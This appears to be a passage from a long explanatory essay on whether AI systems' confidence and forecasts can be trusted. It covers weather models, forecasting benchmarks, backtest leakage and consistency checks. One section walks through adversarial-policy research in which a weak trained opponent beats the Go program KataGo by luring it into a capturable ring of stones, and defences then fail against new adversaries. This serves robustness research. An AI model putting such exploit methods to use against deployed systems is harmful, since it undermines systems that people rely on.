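A ratio of 1 can still hide serious errors because it compares two averages. Suppose calm and stormy days are equally common, and the members' variance is 3 on calm days and 1 on stormy days, while the squared error is 1 on calm days and 3 on stormy days. Both averages are 2, so the ratio is exactly 1, even though the ensemble is overconfident on every stormy day.

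In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested three leading weather models, two based on AI and one that combines AI with physics. They checked whether the models' 90% ranges for temperature and rainfall contained the actual value 90% of the time. Most of the ranges were too narrow, and they did worse on extreme days.

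The result for extreme days is harder to interpret, because the team picked those days by what actually happened. Very hot days are more likely than other days to turn out hotter than the forecast's range, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's ranges would seem too narrow on them. Similarly, a calibrated model would look overconfident on an exam made up of questions it got wrong.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* by fixing the thresholds in advance. They studied temperatures over land throughout 2022 and counted a record whenever the temperature passed the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. They then compared the number of records that occurred with the number each system's probabilities implied. Two of the systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, are AI models from Google. The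 third is the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which they tested both raw and after a standard statistical correction.

| System | Records observed ÷ records forecast | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| Physics ensemble, raw | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% |

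The first column covers forecasts three days ahead, and the second covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. Both AI models gave close to the right number of records. The raw physics ensemble gave far too few, which is consistent with its low spread-skill ratio.

The corrected physics ensemble had the best spread-skill ratio but forecast about 39% more records than occurred. The correction assumes that temperatures follow a bell curve, and the team suspects that this curve gave too much weight to extreme heat. Someone who looked only at average calibration would have trusted this system most. The second column doesn't show the problem either, because a system that forecasts too many records will seldom miss one that occurs.

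These figures depend on which temperatures count as the truth. Meteorologists reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a physics model. For 2022, one widely used reconstruction contains about 796,000 record-breaking temperatures and another about 623,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. The table uses the first, which the AI models had trained on. When checked against the second, the AI models no longer beat the physics ensemble consistently. The team also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models again forecast records better than the physics ensemble. But about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles.

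The study covers only temperature in one year. Temperature is the easy case because it varies smoothly and there are hundreds of thousands of records. Tropical cyclones and extreme rain are rare at any one place, so a similar test of them may have too few events to detect poor calibration.

### Go

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers set out to defeat it. Its neural network learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position by playing an enormous number of games against itself and predicting who would win. Before each move, KataGo also searches through possible continuations, and with about 4,000 search steps it plays much better than the best human players.

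Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million.

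The adversary is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A player that gives itself a 99% chance of winning but loses 97% of its games would have a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. KataGo's estimates were far more accurate in games against itself.

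Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Once it was public, people could exploit it without a computer. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of the time against a KataGo program on a public server. The same trick works against several other superhuman Go programs, so checking KataGo's estimates against a second program's might not have revealed the danger.

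KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 steps. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. For one, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to resist. For the other, they trained a new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the old type had caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each system. The 27% figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR.AI's account of the work.

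| Defended system | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some variant of the ring. Another adversary used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps. The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. Still, training on known attacks gave little protection against new ones, even when people could barely tell the new attacks from the old. We can't tell from win rates alone how confident the defended systems were as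 they lost, but we can tell that they kept misjudging the same kind of position.

### What the better cases share

AlphaFold and the AI weather models learned from many similar cases with known outcomes. In the record-heat study, each global forecast covered about 350,000 points on land, and the outcomes were known within five days. Asch and colleagues use such frequent feedback to correct a model's confidence. Their method widens the model's 90% range after every miss and narrows it after every success. The step after a miss is nine times as large, so the steps balance only when the range misses one time in ten. Within days, the share of outcomes inside the ranges was within one percentage point of the target, whatever the model's original errors. But the method guarantees this accuracy only on average across all days. It improved the ranges for extreme rain only slightly, because feedback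 on rare events is sparse even in weather forecasting.

Training on real errors also matters. AlphaFold's confidence head learned by comparing the accuracy it predicted with the accuracy AlphaFold achieved. WeatherNext 2 was trained with a proper scoring rule that compares the whole range of its forecasts with the actual weather. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) tested a shortcut. The study took three AI models that each produce a single forecast, ran them from 50 slightly altered starting points, and treated the results as an ensemble. None of the four ways of altering the starting points produced an ensemble that matched either an AI model trained to give probabilities or the physics ensemble.

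KataGo had these advantages too. Its win estimate was trained on the results of a huge number of games, but it had played all of them against itself. The adversary steered play into positions that KataGo had not learned to judge from those games. Feedback therefore supports confidence only on cases like the ones that produced it. Models that predict protein structure or weather have no opponent, but people can still look for inputs that they get wrong. Sarti and Cazals cite work in which researchers changed just five residues in a protein, too little to matter biologically, and AlphaFold sometimes predicted a drastically different shape with about the same confidence as before.

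General language models can get frequent feedback on some tasks, such as writing programs that a computer can run or proofs that it can check, but they get none on questions whose answers go unchecked. They also face a much wider range of questions than a system that only forecasts tomorrow's temperature, so an error about a medieval painting is of little use in judging the next answer on geometry.

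Developers can train a language model's stated confidence on its real errors by using questions with known answers and a proper scoring rule, but they cannot train it on errors that nobody has found. AlphaFold has the same limitation, since its confidence head learned only from proteins whose structures experimenters had solved. However, new proteins have the same twenty or so building blocks and obey the same physics as the solved ones, which is a reason to expect the confidence score to be reliable for new proteins too. There is much less reason to expect this of a language model that learned from exam questions and is then asked about a disputed attribution or an unsolved conjecture.

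## What does a good forecasting record show about questions that cannot yet be scored?

Forecasting real events gives a general language model some of the feedback that AlphaFold and the weather models had. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. Nobody knows the answer yet, so the model can't have memorised it and the evaluator can't have picked the question because of it. After a month, the outcome is known and the forecast can be scored. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach the gold standard. It can take months or years, and it assumes that the forecast does not change the outcome.

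### Where AI forecasters stand

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", generated from series such as share prices and conflict statistics. The rest are "market questions" from prediction platforms, where a crowd has already estimated the event's probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

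That conclusion rests on p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for declaring a difference, but that doesn't show that the two sides are equally accurate. The superforecasters also answered different questions, in 2024. The institute adjusts for question difficulty and warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

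The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the old baseline by recruiting professional forecasters every season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a gap of 1.25 points for spring 2026, with a 95% interval from the bots being 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The bots have clearly improved, and any remaining gap between the teams is probably small. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer.

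A bot's ranking depends heavily on which people it is compared with. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in Metaculus's open tournament in spring 2026, and also ranked 33rd against only the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. By August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer tournament, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those bots.

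Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputes the claim of parity. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections deserve consideration. *Not So Fast*, published by the company, argues that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research on superforecasting found that teams beat individuals. It also objects that the questions differ from those its clients ask, which concern emerging risks with little data. For example, whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo counts as a market question, but a sports database largely answers it. The company adds that Metaculus's professionals have always beaten the bots "by a large margin", which was true for much of 2024 and 2025 but not for either season of 2026.

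### How much of the record belongs to the crowd

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the crowd's forecasts. ForecastBench's prompts include the market price, which is the crowd's probability, from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark's own team found a correlation of 0.994 between those prices and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model.

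*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score that pure copying would get. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
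| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat it, and neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. Copying the market price can't fully explain their scores, since both are about five points higher than copying would score. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

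The rows on the baseline models are the most relevant to questions that nobody can score. Without the market price, those models did barely better than a forecaster who answers 50% to every question. The tournament systems are much stronger and can search for information, so they would probably do better, but Dominus had no matched test of them without the price. Many unscored questions have no market price. A record on market questions partly measures skill at using other people's judgment, so it is weak evidence about performance on a question that no informed crowd has considered.

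Luck can also produce a top score, because hundreds of resolved questions can amount to only a few independent tests when many of the answers depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that in September 2024 had to forecast American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the presidential election. A forecaster that treated one candidate's win as certain would have about an even chance of an outstanding record, because the election affects so many of the other questions. With hundreds of entries, the top one may well have made such a bet.

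### A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing

A good calibration record requires even less skill, since the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every evening can have one. It can also make the less useful of two forecasters look better. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals choose a pope from among themselves. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving five favourites 10% each is more useful if one of them wins, but it looks worse calibrated because one in five of those 10% forecasts comes true instead of one in ten.

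In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in the long run, even if an opponent controls the weather and wants the forecasts to fail. If the forecasts were predictable, the opponent could win by keeping the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain was 50% or more and making it rain whenever it was less. The forecaster prevents this by choosing each forecast partly at random, so that the opponent can't predict it even if they know the method.

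A simple version of the method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many more rainy days there have been than that forecast implied. The tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive, so there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a tally of zero or more and the higher has a tally of zero or less. The forecaster picks one of these two at random.

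Suppose the tally is +4 for 30% and −2 for 40%. The forecaster chooses at random, saying 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. Depending on which forecast was made, rain would move the 30% tally further from zero or the 40% tally closer to it, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the expected effects almost cancel, whatever the opponent does. Over many days, the forecasts become calibrated to within about the spacing between the allowed percentages, so finer spacing improves calibration.

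This forecaster uses yesterday's weather to adjust its probabilities, much as Asch and colleagues' method widens a weather model's ranges after a miss, without learning anything about how weather works. A calibration record is therefore poor evidence of understanding, and a forecaster who earned one this way would have no means of staying calibrated on questions whose outcomes never arrive. Beating a well-informed market on the Brier score is harder to do without understanding, because it takes information that traders lack or have misjudged.

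### Testing on past events

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers use backtests. They ask a model to forecast as if it were some past date, then immediately score the forecast against what happened next. Information about the outcome can leak into such a test in several ways.

An evaluator's choice of questions can reveal the answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If an evaluator uses that question in 2025 and already knows the answer, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark, and 10% in another, had resolved early or were trivial for a similar reason.

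Search results can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020. The top results were about American politics, although the date had no special link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another was an old article about the Electoral College, which the search engine presumably ranked highly because of the attack.

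A model's training data may also run past its official cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer might have been a good guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

Evaluators often check for leakage, where a model has already seen the answers, by comparing its scores before and after its training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) compared five leading models' scores on earlier and later questions, all of which resolved at least a month after each model's cutoff, so leakage was impossible. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a pattern that auditors take as a sign of leakage. Models know more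 about the world just after their cutoff than about the world a year later, so their scores fall with time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator can't distinguish this effect from leakage using forecasts and outcomes alone. The evaluator also needs information from outside the test, such as the scores of a comparable model that could not have seen the answers.

A small leak can distort a score badly. In Zhang and Stadie's model, a leaked outcome moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth, which multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². Suppose an event happened and the forecast without the leak was 40%, giving a squared error of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.09. But with their better methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had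 looked suspicious, so backtests can still be useful with a suitable comparison.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

A cleaner backtest would use a model whose training data includes nothing about the period it forecasts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built talkie, a larger model with a cutoff of 1930. Such models could make forecasting over decades testable today, because an evaluator could ask the 1913 model about the 1940s and score the answers immediately.

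So far, researchers have mainly shown that the cutoffs roughly hold. Both models assign lower probabilities to descriptions of later events, while a modern model shows no such drop. On a set of well-known events, talkie described and correctly dated 34.5% of those before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM 6.2%. Each recognised fewer than 1% of the events after its cutoff, even under a looser standard that ignored the date.

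A little text from after the cutoff date still gets into the training data. Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936. TypewriterLM produced text about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because library records list some journals under the year of their first issue and the filter therefore missed later volumes. Even a partial leak can improve a forecasting score considerably, so one such volume could affect a test more than its size suggests.

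Nobody has yet shown that these models forecast well, and Luo and colleagues list this kind of forecasting as future work. The models are also weak. On an easy school science test, where guessing earns about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43% and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a small modern model. Because of this weakness, a poor forecasting record would show little about today's leading systems. A good record would show that some patterns of history are predictable decades ahead, although the twentieth century is only one sequence of events, and many questions about it depend on the same two wars.

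### Conditional and causal forecasts

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they act. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a recession if the opposition wins the next election. Nobody can score that forecast if the opposition loses. A causal forecast estimates how much the opposition's victory would change the chance of a recession, which nobody can observe from a single election.

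The two can differ greatly. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the election. If it is weak, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning, and a recession has a 70% chance of following, whoever wins. If it is strong, those chances are 40% and 10%. The correct conditional forecasts of a recession are then 50% if the opposition wins and 25% if it loses, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

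The blogger Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and suggested building causal forecasts out of many conditional ones, by asking separately about each combination of circumstances such as a weak economy or a war. For a question about an election and the economy, this works only if the list includes every circumstance that affects both. There are no studies of how well the method works in practice.

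Games offer a way to check, because a computer can replay them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used a city simulator, an epidemic model and Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. The team saved a snapshot of each simulated world, gave 24 language models a written report on it, and asked what would happen next. Then they ran the world forward from the snapshot 1,000 times with different random numbers. An event that happens in 300 of the runs has a probability of about 30%. The team could therefore compare a single forecast with the true probability, which no record of real events allows. They scored each forecast f against the true probability q by (f − q)², the part of the expected Brier score that a forecaster can control.

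On conditional questions in Freeciv, models saw one true fact about the future and could then revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, they moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they often moved too far or not far enough, and on average the revisions didn't improve their scores. No model beat a simple baseline that ignored the fact and used the average from other games. Most of the error was already in the forecasts the models made before seeing the fact. A forecaster who ignored the fact but knew the event's true overall probability would have scored 0.015, compared with 0.119 for the average model (lower is better).

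The models did better on a causal question. In the epidemic simulator, a vaccine reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21, and the models forecast the number of later infections. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. However, epidemics follow equations that appear in many textbooks, and when there was no vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a direct calculation from those equations.

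The team ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, so the results probably understate what the best systems can do. It is also unclear how far success in games carries over to real events. Models that scored well in the simulations also tended to do well on Metaculus's benchmark of real events, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but general ability may explain most of that correlation. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, warns that good scores do not validate policy advice for real societies.

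### Long horizons

ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but as Good Judgment observed in April, the ones that have resolved are mostly those with the shortest horizons, so there is almost no record on distant questions. In the meantime, researchers can score forecasters against one another, but agreement among forecasters does not establish that they are correct.

Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer ranges. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast quantities whose growth accelerates and may then abruptly stop, such as infections in an epidemic. The models assigned probabilities across a range of values, and the team scored the whole range with a proper scoring rule. On 1,339 measles seasons from American states between 1928 and 1962, more capable models did better two weeks ahead (a rank correlation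 of 0.64 between ability and score) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). They were better at spotting the exponential growth but then extended it too far.

Knowledge of the subject didn't always improve a model's forecasts. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation. But the model still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

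Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. If the question is whether prices will rise above some threshold, the worst possible Brier score is 1, however far off the underlying price forecast is. In Freeciv, the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse at long-range forecasts of amounts. ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, though the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add forecasts of ranges in autumn 2026.

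In the later study by Lee and colleagues, however, which used the same game with 1,000 replays for every saved position, more capable models forecast amounts better at every horizon. The models also erred in the opposite direction. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but 150 turns ahead they did so 56% of the time, so the models were expecting too little growth. The two studies used different questions and sets of models, and it isn't clear which difference matters, so it would be unwise to conclude that better models generally make worse long-range forecasts. Both studies do suggest that models' ranges become unreliable at long horizons, and a user who doesn't know the direction of the error can't correct for it.

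### Forecasting AI progress

The clearest recent failure by forecasters with good records was in predicting AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

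Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year at 5%. That September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved one, on the equations of fluid flow.

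One such miss is weak evidence, but most of the errors are in the same direction, and the pattern began before 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts for predictions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups easily outperformed educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress.

These misses aren't independent, however. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so many of his forecasts were wrong for the same reason. Hedging like this is sensible, but a forecaster who does it can be well calibrated over many such choices and still be wrong about nearly everything in one field for two years.

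Some forecasts overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd's forecast for AI companies' revenue may also prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far. Adding a fixed amount of speed to every AI forecast would therefore have made some of them worse.

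New AI results arrive every month, so forecasters can revise their views of AI after each surprise. Someone forecasting energy demand or cancer deaths in 2050 also has to assume a pace of AI development, but won't learn for decades how much a wrong assumption affected the forecast.

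## What can consistency checks show when no answers are known?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but an evaluator can already check whether a set of forecasts is consistent. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the next World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general test. An evaluator asks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then looks for replies that violate that relation. A violation proves that at least one reply is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

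The team first tried this on chess. People can rarely judge a strong program's evaluation of a single position, but some pairs of positions must have the same value. For example, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. The team tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting 200,000 artificial positions changed the score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put a player's chance of winning at 68%, but after the player made the move that Leela recommended, its estimate fell to zero.

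Increasing search eightfold cut these failures by a factor of three to seven. A program that looked for bad positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. As with KataGo, a low failure rate on ordinary positions was poor evidence that an opponent would find few failures.

The language models in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, failed far more often. The team asked them for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 53% of cases for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% for GPT-4. The models also forecast that some sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible. The team then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, based on their criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the real record but changed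 its decision after the team made the record worse. These models are obsolete, but evaluators can still apply the method to much stronger models because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

### Dutch books and arbitrage

A model that gives 51% to an event and 50% to its negation slightly breaks the rule that the two probabilities must sum to 100%. Researchers measure how badly a set of probabilities breaks such rules with an idea from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as prices for bets.

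Suppose a model gives 60% to A and 60% to not-A. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution fits them all. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if an evaluator searches every combination of bets on a set of replies and finds no Dutch book, no other test of those replies can find an incoherence.

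The same fault appears in the model's squared error. If A happens, the 60% forecasts have a total error of (1 − 0.6)² + 0.6² = 0.52, and if A doesn't happen the total is also 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50% makes it 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, a guaranteed gain of 0.02. For any forecasts a for A and b for not-A, the best correction takes half of the excess, a + b − 1, off each, and

guaranteed gain = (a + b − 1)² / 2

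The guarantee covers only the combined error of the two forecasts. If A happens, moving both forecasts from 60% to 50% lowers the error on not-A from 0.36 to 0.25 but raises the error on A from 0.16 to 0.25, so someone who asked only about A would have been better off with the original 60%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines its arbitrage measure as the largest improvement in score that correcting the forecasts can guarantee. It uses a logarithmic score instead of squared error because a logarithmic score gives more weight to mistakes near 0% and 100%. For example, the probabilities given for A and not-A should sum to 100%, and the pairs 50% and 60%, and 89% and 1%, both miss that total by ten points. But in the second pair, the forecast for A implies an 11% chance of not-A, while the forecast for not-A is 1%, which is a much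 more serious disagreement for anyone insuring against not-A.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the gambler's guaranteed profit per dollar staked. The 60/60 model scores 0.1, since the gambler makes 20 cents on two $1 tickets. In one of the paper's tests, a model put a 40% chance on a share's return falling in one range, 38.33% on the range next to it, and 81.67% on the two ranges combined. The separate forecasts add up to only 78.33%, so a gambler who spread $1 of stakes equally over three bets would be certain to make about 1.1 cents.

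### The main checks

| Check | Rule | Replies that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A 60%, not A 60% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | A 30%, B 50%, both 40% |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | A 50%, B if A 50%, both 40% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | A 30%, A if B 50%, A if not B 25%, B 60% |

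The expected evidence check tests whether today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts expected later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a recession if the opposition wins an election and 25% if it loses, and gives the opposition a 60% chance of winning. After the election, the recession forecast will be either 50% or 25%, which averages to 40% when weighted by the chance of each result. Today's forecast must therefore be 40%. A forecaster who says 30% today expects, on average, to raise that forecast after the election, and has no reason to wait until then.

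Some checks are easier than others to pass without any knowledge of the answers. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and expected evidence checks perfectly. It fails the conditional check because it also answers 50% for the probability that two events both happen, which should be 50% × 50%, or 25%.

### How closely does coherence track accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more coherent forecasters are also more accurate. They used eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions that had resolved by the end of August 2024. They asked thousands of sets of related questions, measured how badly each forecaster broke each consistency rule, and compared the results with Brier scores, which measure accuracy.

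The conditional check tracked accuracy best. Across forecasters, its arbitrage measure had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. With all ten checks combined, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure.

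Part of this correlation arises because models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark unrelated to forecasting, also had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The combined checks had somewhat stronger correlations, but the study covered few AI forecasters, all of them now old.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in fifteen newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a share's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of each of 14 related events on the next trading day. The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

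The models' rankings on coherence and accuracy agree much more closely than the sizes of the differences between models. Guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. One model can therefore be far more coherent than another but only slightly more accurate. Daily share returns are very hard to predict, which limits how much more accurate any model can be than the others. Some models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

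Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can score yet. Guaranteed profit was 0.007 to 0.008 per dollar, more than three times the next-day figure. This measures the model's coherence on unchecked questions. We can draw conclusions about its accuracy in 2035 only if we assume that the relation between coherence and accuracy found on checked questions still holds there.

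Correlations across models help someone choose a model, but a person who already has one needs to know which of its answers to doubt. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this within seven frontier models. Each item gave a model some records and asked for a probability that depended on something the records did not state. In one item, several sources reported on whether a textile plant would close, and each source was either careful or careless. The model had to estimate the chance of closure directly. In separate sessions, it also estimated the chance that one newspaper was careful, and the chance of closure in each case. The correct figures were 25.8% for a careful newspaper, and then 11.4% for closure if it was careful and 37.4% if it was careless, so the direct answer should be

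0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash measured the gap between each model's direct answer and the answer implied by its responses to the parts of the question. The gap is measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when p is near 50%.

A model may also answer differently just because the wording has changed. To separate this noise from lasting disagreement, Potash asked some items in three wordings and averaged each item's gap over them. Some noise survives in an average of three, so the calculation subtracts it:

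persistent gap² = average of r̄² − σ²/3

Here r̄ is an item's average gap and σ² is the variance between wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Correlation of gap with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.57 |
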